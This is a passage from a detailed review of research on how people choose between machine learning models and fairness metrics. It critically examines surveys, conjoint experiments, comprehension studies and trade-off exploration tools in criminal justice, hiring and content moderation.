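These inferences assume that a choice reflects priorities the person already has, and that the person understands the numbers. Even the well-educated participants in Ali and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with some of the practice questions about confusion matrices, and several wanted to see sensitivity alongside the raw counts. A person who misreads a flow chart still produces a cost ratio, and a researcher could not detect the mistake from the ratio alone.

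The person's priorities also have to be stable. The search's 20 questions make sense only if the person's weight stays the same from the first question to the last. Ali and colleagues asked their further questions directly afterwards, so the high agreement shows consistency within one session, but not whether the same people would give similar answers a month later.

Finally, the answer must not depend on how the researcher describes the models. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) makes this explicit by treating a comparison of two classifiers and a comparison of their statistics as the same question, because the metric depends only on those statistics. Researchers may therefore ask it in whichever form is practical. In the patient example, "Model A catches 90% of the ill and Model B catches 60%" gives the same information as "Model A misses 10% of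 the ill and Model B misses 40%". Suppose a doctor who also knows the false alarm rates picks B after the first sentence and A after the second. Choosing B implies a cost ratio below 4.5 and choosing A implies one above it, so no single weight fits both answers.

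## Surveys that infer priorities from repeated choices

The first test of metric elicitation with people had ten participants. Other researchers have asked hundreds or thousands of people to choose between models and inferred the respondents' priorities from their answers. These surveys usually ask each person too few questions to estimate that person's priorities reliably, so the findings depend heavily on how the researchers interpret the answers.

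### Which of two models discriminates more

In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues tested which mathematical definition of fairness best matches lay people's judgements. They recruited 100 people for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had registered in advance their predictions that most answers about crime would fit equal false positive or false negative rates, and that most answers about cancer would fit equal accuracy.

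Participants compared two equally accurate algorithms on ten people at a time and said which was more discriminatory. There were 9,262 possible questions. Identifying the definition that a simulated participant was following took at least 600 randomly chosen questions, but only about 20 when each question was chosen based on the earlier answers.

The procedure starts by giving each of four definitions a probability of 25%. For each definition it computes a rate for every group, such as the share of the group predicted to reoffend, and measures how unequal those rates are:

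E = (1 / 2*N*) · Σ [(*b*_G / μ)² − 1]

Here *N* is the number of groups, *b*_G is the rate in group G, and μ is the average of the rates. E is 0 when the rates are equal. Srivastava and colleagues apply the logit formula to inequality. They assume that someone who follows a definition will call the first algorithm more discriminatory with probability exp(E₁) / (exp(E₁) + exp(E₂)).

One participant justified a choice by writing that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". If the groups are the four combinations of race and gender, such an algorithm has an E of 1.5 for demographic parity. A follower of demographic parity would pick it 82% of the time over an algorithm that flags all four groups equally often. If the two algorithms tie on the other three definitions, followers of those definitions would pick at random. Picking the first algorithm once would then raise the probability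 that a participant follows demographic parity from 25% to 35%, and picking it six times in a row would raise it to 86%. The researchers counted a participant as matching a definition once its probability passed 80%.

| Definition that matched | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal shares of wrong predictions among positive ones | 2% | 0% |
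| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Both registered hypotheses were wrong. Demographic parity was the clear favorite, and preferences varied little by gender, race, age, education or politics, although 74% of the participants were liberal.

Participants may have followed demographic parity because it is the easiest definition to check. It only requires counting the positive predictions in each group, while the other three require comparing predictions with true outcomes. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 participants a menu that displayed the rates for all four definitions. They report that most people still followed demographic parity, but this is true only for crime, where 17 of 20 did, and not for cancer, where 9 of 20 did.

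The researchers also repeated the study with 50 participants per scenario, replacing demographic parity with two other definitions. About half then had no clear match, which the researchers take as support for their original result. But in the crime scenario, 32% matched equal false positive rates and 18% matched equal false negative rates, the latter up from 4% when demographic parity was on the list. A match therefore shows that a definition fits better than the others on the list, though it may still fit badly.

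### Accuracy against equality

Because the two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, the answers cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. A separate survey in the same paper asked about this directly. Participants chose the most ethically desirable of three algorithms:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
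| Algorithm 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Algorithm 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Like Model E in the earlier example, Algorithm 3 is worse for both groups but perfectly equal. The frontier formula of Liang and colleagues roughly indicates the priorities behind each choice. A person who puts a weight of 1 on each group's errors should choose Algorithm 1 if their weight on the gap is below 0.75, Algorithm 2 if it is between 0.75 and 5, and Algorithm 3 if it is above 5.

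Participants saw the choice in high-stakes and low-stakes versions, which were skin cancer and flu in medicine, and prison sentences and bail in the courts. In both settings, they gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high. However, the court questions also differed in the errors they described. The prison question mentioned both people wrongly jailed and people wrongly left free who might commit serious crimes, while the bail question mentioned only defendants who had to put up $2,000 unnecessarily. Some participants may have been reacting to the extra danger to the public.

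More recent surveys also find that people tend to prioritize accuracy. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, in which about 9,000 respondents chose between pairs of profiles whose features varied at random. Each profile described a human or an algorithm deciding on pretrial release or bank loans, and gave the resulting crime or default rate and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities. Efficiency, meaning a low crime or default rate, mattered most to respondents, and fairness, meaning a small gap between the two false positive rates, mattered least. But the profiles didn't state the gap, so respondents had to subtract one rate from the other to take it into account.

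*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) describes the options in words. In scenarios about prison, mortgages and insurance, participants significantly preferred high bias with no inaccuracy to the three other combinations. No option was a clear favourite in a scenario about jobs. When the trade-off was instead between bias and membership inference, a privacy attack that reveals whether a person's data helped to train a model, participants in the prison and job scenarios favoured the option with no bias. How much people care about fairness thus seems to depend on what they have to give up for it. The wording may also have made the favoured options more attractive, since each was described as removing one problem entirely, although no real model can achieve "no inaccuracy" in decisions like these.

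### When two kinds of equality conflict

Developers may also have to choose which kind of equality to aim for. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two models for deciding whether to grant bail. One model treated Black and White defendants equally on one property and unequally on another, and the second model did the reverse.

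The properties were accuracy, false positives (defendants wrongly denied bail), outcomes (the chance of getting bail) and whether the model used race. Six pairs of properties, with either Black or White defendants at a disadvantage, made 12 versions of the comparison. Each participant saw only one version, with the rates in bar charts. In the version that set accuracy against false positives, the models looked like this:

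| | Accuracy in the two groups | False positive rate in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model with equal accuracy | 61% and 61% | 45% and 24% |
| Model with equal false positives | 79% and 53% | 35% and 35% |

Most participants preferred equal false positives to equal accuracy, both when White defendants were at a disadvantage (54% to 15%) and when Black defendants were (57% to 18%). The rest were unsure. The makers of COMPAS, by contrast, defended it as equally accurate for both races, although its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

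Harrison and colleagues interpret the result as a preference about which rate to equalise, but a participant who cared only about overall accuracy could have made the same choice. If the groups are equally large, the more popular model classifies about 66% of defendants correctly and the other about 61%, while their overall false positive rates are almost the same.

Most of the other comparisons had no clear winner. Participants preferred equal false positives to equal outcomes by 47% to 16% when White defendants were at a disadvantage, but had no significant preference when Black defendants were. In the nine versions without a significant preference, at least 24% of participants favoured each side. Harrison and colleagues warn developers that a survey is unlikely to settle such a choice, because a choice backed by a bare majority would leave many people unhappy. Each version had about 40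 participants, who made one comparison each, so the study cannot estimate any individual's metric weights.

Equal outcomes, also called demographic parity, were the clear favourite in the study by Srivastava and colleagues a year earlier. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the display may explain why the results differ. Their participants could read the false positive rates off a chart, while most of the earlier participants had to work them out from individual predictions. The questions also differed. Srivastava and colleagues asked which model discriminates more, while Harrison and colleagues asked which one people wanted to see in use.

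### Answering in an assigned role

Participants in these surveys judged the models as members of the public. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Integrate the Preferences for AI Metrics*, Yokota and Nakao (2022) instead divided 739 online participants at random into four stakeholder groups and asked them to rank five models. Ranking five models is efficient because one answer provides ten pairwise comparisons. Yokota and Nakao used the rankings to calculate how each group prioritised the metrics.

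The groups' priorities differed in ways that suited their roles. Participants were assigned roles at random, so the roles must have caused the differences. But this may only show that people can work out what someone in a given position is supposed to want. A participant who plays a defendant for a few minutes does not risk prison, and real defendants might have other priorities.

Yokota and Nakao also tested whether people's priorities change when they learn about the other stakeholders, and detected no change. This suggests that a short description of other people's positions may not bring stakeholders closer together, but it is little evidence about discussion, in which people can question each other and respond. The result also doesn't prove that there is no effect. To show that any effect is negligible, researchers must decide beforehand how small a negligible effect would be and then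 show that the true effect is smaller.

### Seven weights from twenty picks

Assigning roles also assumes that people in the same role want similar things. Yokota and Nakao (2025) instead grouped people by their choices. In December 2022, they surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, keeping 837 and excluding 263 others, mostly for failing attention checks.

Each participant made 20 choices between two job-matching models. For each choice, a table listed ten applicants and showed their race (Black or White), expertise (high or low), whether an employer had actually hired them, and each model's prediction. The table showed no metrics. The researchers used a logit model to estimate each person's seven weights, then grouped people with similar weights into five clusters.

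| Cluster | People | Reported priorities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity over precision, no clear leaning on fairness |
| B | 368 | Precision over specificity, no clear leaning on fairness |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity and the selection of experts; little interest in disparate impact |
| D | 29 | Little interest in equal opportunity or the selection of experts |
| E | 22 | Disparate impact and specificity; little interest in equal opportunity |

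Clusters A and B make up 89% of the sample, but the design of the questions makes it doubtful that most people care about performance and have no strong views on fairness.

In every question, the two models disagreed about two of the ten applicants and were both right about the other eight. If the model that was right about each of those two applicants was picked at random, about half of the questions compared a perfect model with one that was 80% accurate. In the rest, each model was right about one of the two applicants, so both were 90% accurate.

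| How the models differ | Accuracy | What the pick can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One is right about both applicants and the other is wrong about both | 100% and 80% | Little about performance, since the perfect model is at least as good on all four performance metrics |
| Each makes one error, and both errors are of the same kind | 90% each | Nothing about performance, since the models tie on all four metrics |
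| Each makes one error, one a false positive and the other a false negative | 90% each | Whether the person prefers higher sensitivity, or higher specificity and precision |

If half of the applicants in each table had been hired, only five or six of the 20 questions would be of the last type, the only type that involves a trade-off between two kinds of error.

Even in these questions, participants never had to choose between higher specificity and higher precision, the choice that separates cluster A from cluster B. When both models are right about the other eight applicants, the model with fewer false positives is better on both metrics, and models with equally many false positives tie on both. (This excludes tables in which a model predicts no hires, where precision is undefined.)

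The logit model can still produce separate weights because the two metrics change by slightly different amounts. With five hires among the ten applicants, one false positive lowers specificity from 100% to 80% and precision from 100% to 83%. When two metrics move together this closely, raising one weight and lowering the other barely changes how well the model fits, so a few inconsistent picks can decide which weight comes out positive. Noise of this kind would produce two mirror-image clusters of about the same size, with similar people in both. Clusters A and B fit that description, since they differ in size by nine people and no demographic attribute was strongly associated with either. The split may still be real, but it would take new questions to show that.

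The paper is also inconsistent about the two clusters. In the results section, A favours specificity and B favours precision, but a later passage reverses them. The first version is probably right, because the discussion repeats it elsewhere.

Other metrics overlap too. Equal opportunity compares sensitivity between the races, and Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that they could not tell whether a person cared about equal opportunity or sensitivity. As in the patient example, accuracy's weight could not be estimated separately if every table had the same number of hires. Each person also made only 20 picks, fewer than three per weight. If some weighted sum of the metrics explains all of a person's picks, the standard estimation method, which Yokota and Nakao used, gives no finite weights, because larger weights always fit slightly better.

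The lack of interest in fairness may also be an artefact of the study's formula. Disparate impact here is the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for White applicants, so 1 means equality. The formula multiplies this ratio by a weight, so a positive weight favours higher ratios even above 1. Someone who always wants the ratio as close to 1 as possible would prefer 1 to 0.8, which counts as favouring a higher ratio, and 1 to 1.25, which counts as favouring a lower one. Over many questions these choices could cancel out and leave a weight near zero, so a person who cared deeply about equality could end up in cluster A or B. The measure of equal opportunity has the same problem.

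The measure that the paper calls counterfactual fairness is the share of all applicants who have high expertise and whom the model predicts will be hired. The measure doesn't take race into account, so someone whose choices give it a high weight may just want employers to hire experts.

The small clusters contain 92 people in total, and their demographic profiles are based on very few of them. Cluster D has six non-white members, when about three would be expected by chance, yet Yokota and Nakao describe it as strongly associated with being non-white. The profile of cluster C is better supported, since 23 of its 41 members (56%) had more than five years of programming experience, compared with about 35% of the whole sample. The question of whether developers should give such small groups extra weight when combining preferences arises only if the clusters are real.

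Of Yokota and Nakao's participants, 94.8% said they had experience developing machine learning models. In the Mechanical Turk sample that Harrison and colleagues recruited a few years earlier, 77% reported no experience with machine learning. Yokota and Nakao accept the 94.8% figure and warn that people with less experience might find the task harder. It seems more likely that many of their participants misunderstood the question or exaggerated, which would also cast doubt on their other answers.

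### Errors and human decisions in hiring

Conjoint experiments avoid much of this overlap by displaying each feature and varying it independently of the others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) used one in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* to study what job applicants want from hiring systems. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, another site for paid participants. About 75% said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each participant made eight choices between two systems, each time picking the one they would rather be evaluated by.

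The systems varied in six features. One was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%). These rates equal a sensitivity of 90%, 80% or 70%, and don't measure how many unqualified applicants the system accepts. Another was who decides: the AI alone, a human after the AI screens the applicants, or a human after the AI makes suggestions. The other four were an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

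Each extra percentage point of wrongful rejections made respondents 1.4 percentage points less likely to choose a system, so cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made them 28.5 points more likely to choose it. Having a human decide, rather than the AI alone, made them 27.2 points more likely to choose it, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by 19 percentage points.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen | Cut in wrongful rejections with the same effect |
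|---|---|---|
| A human decides | 27.2 points | 19 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points | 11 points |
| Human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points | 9 points |
| Explanation | 12.8 points | 9 points |
| Bias audit | 6.8 points | 5 points |

Wang and colleagues warn that the effects they report are not rates at which anyone would trade one feature for another. The effects therefore don't show that a typical applicant would accept 19 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in return for a human decision.

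An extreme case shows why. Suppose half of the respondents look only at who decides, the other half look only at wrongful rejections, and everyone picks at random when the systems tie on the feature they care about. In this design, human involvement would have an effect of 25 points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% would have one of 33 points. The same division gives an exchange rate of 15 percentage points, although no respondent would trade any amount of one feature for the other.

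An average effect can also have the opposite sign from the effect for most people. If human involvement raised the chance of choosing a system by 10 points for 60% of people and lowered it by 50 points for the other 40%, the average effect would be −14 points even though most people preferred human involvement. Here, 77% of respondents chose systems with human involvement at a higher rate than systems without it, which is some evidence against such a split. That figure is rough, however, because each respondent made only eight choices.

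The exchange rate also depends on the range of values in the experiment. An employer whose system wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants cannot cut that rate by 19 points, and we cannot tell from these data how applicants would weigh a cut from 8% to 4%. Within the range that Wang and colleagues tested, the effect was close to linear. Respondents chose systems 64%, 50% and 36% of the time when the wrongful rejection rate was 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively.

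The experiment also tested whether features matter more when a system makes more errors. If applicants valued human review after a rejection only because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible. The estimated change was 0.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.2, well within that limit. The option of a human evaluation from the start and the bias audit also passed the test. For these three features, a sum of separate weights describes the choices reasonably well. Human involvement did not pass. Its effect was about 29 points at the two lower error rates and 24 points at the highest, but whether that decline is statistically significant depends on the type of model.

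Applicants may value a right of review as a form of respect, whatever it achieves. Respondents may also have doubted that a review would work in a system with many errors, or assumed that an employer who offers a review makes fewer mistakes than the display showed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues were more cautious than Yokota and Nakao about differences between individuals. They simulated respondents who all had the same preference for human involvement and measured how much their choices would vary by chance. The standard deviation between simulated respondents was 0.27, compared with 0.30 between real ones, so most of the apparent variation in this preference could be noise. The same kind of simulation would help show whether clusters A and B in the job-matching survey are real.

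### Choices without consequences

None of these choices affected which model anyone used. Srivastava and colleagues note that their participants had nothing personal at stake and might have answered differently if the algorithm could have been used to judge them. The job seekers in the 2026 experiment were closer to real stakeholders, but they were not applying for a job through either system. They also gave up nothing to get the extra rights they chose, whereas in practice a human review may take weeks and end in the same decision.

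People's stated views of a system may not predict what they will do. On a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues' respondents averaged 2.85 for belief that employers have the right to use AI in hiring and 3.24 for intention to apply to employers that do. About 8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply, so an employer cannot infer from plentiful applications that applicants approve of its system.

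The samples are also narrow. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of whether people see algorithmic decisions as fair, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports a discrete choice experiment with a broader sample, in which 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose between AI systems with different traits. But surveys that ask about error rates and fairness between groups still draw mostly on Americans who do paid tasks online.

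Hypothetical choices are still good evidence of what people respond to. When researchers vary a feature at random and choices change with it, the feature caused the change, at least for those participants and that display. The 2026 finding that applicants care about both wrongful rejections and who makes the decision is therefore fairly secure. The size of each effect is less certain outside the experiment, because it depends on which other features and values the researchers included.

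A forced choice also cannot show whether people find either option acceptable. The hiring experiment did not let respondents reject both systems, although they could rate each one separately. Harrison and colleagues asked their participants whether they would prefer a human judge to either model, and a significant majority would in eight of the 12 versions. One model granted bail to more Black than White defendants without using race. Of the participants who saw it, 81% rated it mostly or completely fair, but only 44% would rather have a model than a judge make the decision.

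## Studies of comprehension and of tools for exploring trade-offs

A job seeker who chooses between hiring systems by their rates of wrongful rejection has to understand only one percentage. Many comparisons of models are harder and may require people to read a confusion matrix or understand a rule such as equal opportunity. If people misunderstand the matrix or rule, their choice is poor evidence of their priorities. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups tested how well non-experts understand such matrices and rules. Around the same time, researchers began building tools that let people explore a trade-off curve and pick a model from it.

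### Understanding a fairness rule

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave people a fairness rule and tested their understanding of it. Their first survey, in August 2019, had 147 American participants whose education and ethnicity roughly matched the census. It didn't mention algorithms and presented demographic parity as a rule that a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, had to follow. Nine questions tested whether participants could apply the rule, including one on whether it always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't).

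Participants answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout would get about four right.

When asked how they had answered, 57 of 146 participants said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of the right decision instead of the rule. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, compared with about seven for those who used only the rule. They were also worse at explaining the rule in their own words, so Saha and colleagues conclude that they had failed to understand it rather than rejected it. Similarly, when a researcher shows people a fairness metric and asks which model they prefer, some may answer according to a different idea of fairness without the researcher noticing.

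The second survey, in January and February 2020, randomly assigned 349 people to one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal. The average score was 53%, not far above what guessing would produce. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. The rule about false negatives was the hardest, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity.

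Some of the 11-point difference in that last comparison may come from which questions Saha and colleagues kept for each rule. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether people who get one question right tend to get the others right too, was 0.71 in the first survey, which is usually considered acceptable, but only 0.38 in the second. They therefore dropped the questions that fitted poorly, separately for each rule, which left seven questions for demographic parity and four for the false negative rule.

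The negative wording of the false negative rule may also have made it harder to understand. The rule compared the shares of qualified men and qualified women who do *not* get an offer, and several participants wondered why a manager would turn down qualified people at all. The rule is mathematically the same as equal opportunity, which requires equal shares of qualified men and women to *get* an offer. Saha and colleagues did not test that version, so the idea itself may not have been what participants found difficult.

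People who understood a rule better tended to like it less, but the correlation was weak in the second survey. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. In the second, the correlation between liking a rule and understanding it was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. If the correlation were strong, a fairness metric could be popular partly because people misunderstood it.

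Researchers also cannot rely on people to report their own confusion. Participants who felt more confident scored higher in the first survey, but confidence and score were unrelated in the second.

### Redrawing the confusion matrix

Non-experts can struggle to read confusion matrices. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 more about a standard matrix of results from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In the survey, 98% had trouble with the terms. One interviewee could not tell whether "positive" meant that a defendant was labelled high risk or had reoffended. In the survey, 54% were also unsure in which direction to read the table, and 45% confused totals with their parts, for example by counting everyone labelled high risk when the question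 was only about those who had also reoffended.

Shen and colleagues then ran an experiment in August 2019 with 483 Mechanical Turk workers who had never heard of a confusion matrix. Each participant saw one of five displays of results for two groups of defendants and answered 11 questions. Four of the displays replaced the technical terms with plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended".

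| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | Rated ease of understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels made the biggest difference and are free to add. They mainly helped people find the right number. The average score rose from 2.75 to 3.58 on the four questions that required only this. It rose from 2.63 to 2.86 on the four that required comparing groups or working out percentages, which was not significant.

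Percentages matter more than single cells when people choose a model, and they are easy to mix up. One question was what share of the people who did not reoffend were labelled high risk, and another was what share of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. For Model A in the patient example, the corresponding figures are 20% and 67%. Someone who confuses the two would think most healthy people would be treated unnecessarily under Model A.

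The flow chart, which the reader follows from the prediction to the outcome, helped with these harder questions. Its overall advantage over the relabelled matrix was statistically significant, but would not be after a standard correction for comparing three charts with the matrix. The flow chart also did not differ significantly from the bar chart. Participants didn't find the flow chart easier to understand, although they answered more questions correctly with it. Shen and colleagues think this is because people are more used to tables.

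Other researchers have since adopted these designs. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* combines the flow chart and the bar chart, as does Ali and colleagues' interface, and adds the total numbers of positive and negative cases and predictions. Shen and colleagues tested each chart separately, so their experiment does not show whether the two work better together than one alone. An earlier design, Classee, uses simplified bar charts. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) compared it with confusion matrices and ROC curves, which plot a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. They recruited users with three levels of expertise because designers usually make such charts for experts who want to improve a classifier.

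### A tool for exploring the trade-off curve

Shen and colleagues' participants answered questions about one algorithm and did not have to choose between several. *Designing Interfaces to Help Stakeholders Comprehend, Navigate, and Manage Algorithmic Trade-Offs* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that lets people without technical training explore many models and pick one. The models predict whether a defendant will commit another offence within two years. The researchers drew two balanced datasets from COMPAS records gathered by the news organisation ProPublica, one with 1,500 Black and 1,500 White defendants and the other with 800 men and 800 women.

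The tool has two controls. The first is a slider for the decision threshold, which trades false negatives (here, people who reoffend after the model predicted they would not) against false positives. The second is a curve that shows the trade-off between total errors and disparity by race or gender, whichever the user chooses, at the current threshold. Each point on the curve is a model, which the user selects by clicking.

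A panel next to the controls shows the selected model's results in one of two ways. The visual view is a confusion matrix with a dot for each defendant, and the text view gives the same numbers in sentences. Both also state the total number of errors and the disparity, which Yu and colleagues define as

disparity = max( |FP₁ − FP₂|, |FN₁ − FN₂| )

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group. If one group has 60 more false positives and the other has 40 more false negatives, the disparity is 60.

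Yu and colleagues used counts because lay people find them easier than rates, but equal counts do not guarantee equal rates, even when the groups are the same size. Suppose that two groups have 1,500 people each, and that 800 people in the first and 950 in the second do not reoffend. If each group has 200 false positives, the false positive rates are 25% and 21%. Participants who minimised disparity in this tool were therefore not necessarily choosing equal opportunity or any other condition that compares rates.

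### Did the tool improve understanding?

Yu and colleagues tested the tool on Mechanical Turk in August 2019. They recruited 301 people, excluded 15 who failed an attention check, and analysed the answers of the remaining 286. Participants used the visual view, the text view or no tool, and answered six multiple-choice questions. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and five cents for answering "I don't know", which discouraged guessing.

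| Share of questions answered correctly | No tool (107 people) | Visual view (93 people) | Text view (86 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts (four questions) | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Trade-offs (two questions) | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

The trade-off questions were simple, such as whether reducing false negatives makes false positives increase, decrease or stay the same. Someone guessing among those three answers would be right a third of the time, so the group without the tool did little better than chance. Both views clearly helped, although even with the text view about a third of the answers were not correct.

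The gain is easy to overstate because there were only two such questions, and the text view raised the average by about 0.6 of a question. Participants could also use the tool while answering, so the scores reflect their ability to find the answers with its help, not to remember them. Participants without the tool rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 5.3 out of 7, and the ratings in the other two groups were not significantly different.

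Yu and colleagues published a revised version of the study the following year as *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The preprint described the ten-point difference between the text and visual views as marginally significant, but the revised paper reports no significant difference. It also omits the preprint's claims that the visual view particularly helped people with a degree and the text view particularly helped people over 34. The preprint's analysis could not support those claims, because it estimated the difference between older and younger people within each tool group but assumed no such difference among people without the tool. If older participants did better on the questions with or without the tool, the text view would have appeared to help them more.

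### Which models people picked

The 179 people with access to the tool also had to find the model that best matched their values. For the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, 29.4% picked the model in the middle, which made the fewest errors overall. Among the rest, more people preferred to reduce false negatives than false positives.

These participants preferred to reduce false negatives, which means releasing fewer defendants who would reoffend and detaining more who would not. The published paper reverses this preference by describing the participants as more willing to release defendants who might reoffend than to detain defendants who would not.

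It is also unclear why the middle model was popular. Some participants may have wanted the fewest errors, and others a balance between the two kinds of error. The middle of a slider is also an obvious choice for someone with no strong opinion. To distinguish these motives, researchers could move the model with the fewest errors away from the middle and see whether people still choose it.

When the trade-off was between errors and disparity, more people chose an extreme, with 21.8% of participants choosing the model with the least disparity and 16.8% the one with the fewest errors. Most of the others chose a model in between, more often one closer to the low-disparity end. Yu and colleagues report the choices from the text and graphical views together, so the results do not show whether the two views led people to different models.

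### How accurate was the fairest model?

At one threshold, moving along the race curve from the model with the fewest errors to the one with the least disparity cuts disparity from 158 to 21 and raises errors from 1,253 to 1,651, an average of almost three more errors for each point of disparity removed. Whether the fairest model is still usable depends on how many defendants these counts cover, and neither version of the paper gives that number.

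The errors were probably counted on the set of 3,000 defendants balanced by race. If so, the error rate rises from 41.8% to 55.0%, and the fairest model makes more errors than a coin toss, which would make about 1,500. A coin toss would also, on average, give both groups the same error rate, though not necessarily the same number of errors.

Other details do not fit that reading. Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.5% for their basic model on the race data, which would mean about 855 errors among 3,000 people, and one participant described the algorithm's accuracy as around 70%. But the other possible denominators fit no better. The 30% of the race data that they set aside for testing contains only 900 people, too few for 1,253 errors. ProPublica's original 11,757 defendants would give error rates of 11% to 14%, far below the basic model's 28.5%.

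People who minimised disparity may have accepted a moderate loss of accuracy, or they may have chosen a model that no court should use. The reader cannot tell which from the count of 1,651 errors without also knowing the total number of cases. An error rate or a comparison with tossing a coin would have been clearer.

### Trust and the views of experts

After using the tool, 22.3% of participants in the two groups that had it trusted the algorithm more, and 25.1% trusted it less. Some of these changes would have happened without the tool, since 30% of the people who didn't have it also changed their answers after the comprehension questions. Some participants said that seeing the results helped them understand the algorithm. Others concluded that its developers could adjust it to produce almost any result they wanted. Both reactions are reasonable, and reporting only average trust would have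 hidden them.

Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts for about half an hour each. The preprint describes them as researchers who had studied algorithms in criminal justice, with backgrounds in computer science, statistics, law and justice. All six learned to use the tool quickly and identified the trade-offs correctly. One said the tool makes the trade-offs clear but cannot settle the ethical question of where to draw the line. Another found it hard to imagine policymakers using the tool together, and thought it better suited to teaching the public.

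A third expert described a different method, in which stakeholders tell the statistician how bad one error is compared with the other, and the statistician sets the threshold. If they consider a false positive three times as bad as a false negative, the model should label people as likely to reoffend only when their estimated risk is above 75%. This method doesn't require a slider, but most participants in Ali and colleagues' study would have struggled to name such a ratio with confidence.

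The same expert wanted the tool to include five more definitions of fairness and a control for the cost ratio. Another expert warned that each addition would make the tool less intuitive. The interviews are not enough to determine how much detail is best, and none of the researchers interviewed was a judge or defendant facing a real decision.

### Adding fairness information in stages

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners, recruited in July and August 2022, to imagine picking a model to flag toxic comments on a new social media platform. The researchers introduced the information in stages and asked for a choice after each one, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants could see errors and disparity together from the start.

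The three candidates used the same language model but were trained differently. Model A was trained in the standard way, with equal weight given to toxic and non-toxic comments. Model B was trained for individual fairness, which means treating similar cases alike. For example, its classification of a comment should not change when "gay" replaces "American". Model C was trained for group fairness, which here means similar accuracy on comments that mention different groups.

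Participants first saw overall accuracy and confusion matrices. They then saw accuracy on comments that mentioned particular minorities, and after that four sentences in which the identity word varied. Finally, they ran ten checks of their own, on examples that they wrote or the researchers supplied.

| Information just added | Chose Model A | Chose Model B | Chose Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 (88%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
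| Accuracy for groups | 10 (42%) | 2 (8%) | 12 (50%) |
| Sentences with different identity words | 7 (29%) | 16 (67%) | 1 (4%) |
| The participant's own checks | 9 (38%) | 11 (46%) | 4 (17%) |

At each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one whose training matched the information just added. Ashktorab and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of metrics can strongly influence decisions. The models' overall results make the shift even more striking:

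| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments whose classification stayed the same when the identity word changed | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average difference between accuracy on minority groups and overall accuracy | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |

Models B and C are almost identical on all three measures, and B is slightly better on the group measure that C's training targeted. Yet after the group stage, 12 people chose C and two chose B, while after the next stage, one chose C and 16 chose B. Participants did not see these summary figures for fairness, only results for a few groups and four sentences. A different set of examples might have favoured the other model. The choice of examples may have affected people's preference between B and C more than whether the display concerned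 groups or individuals.

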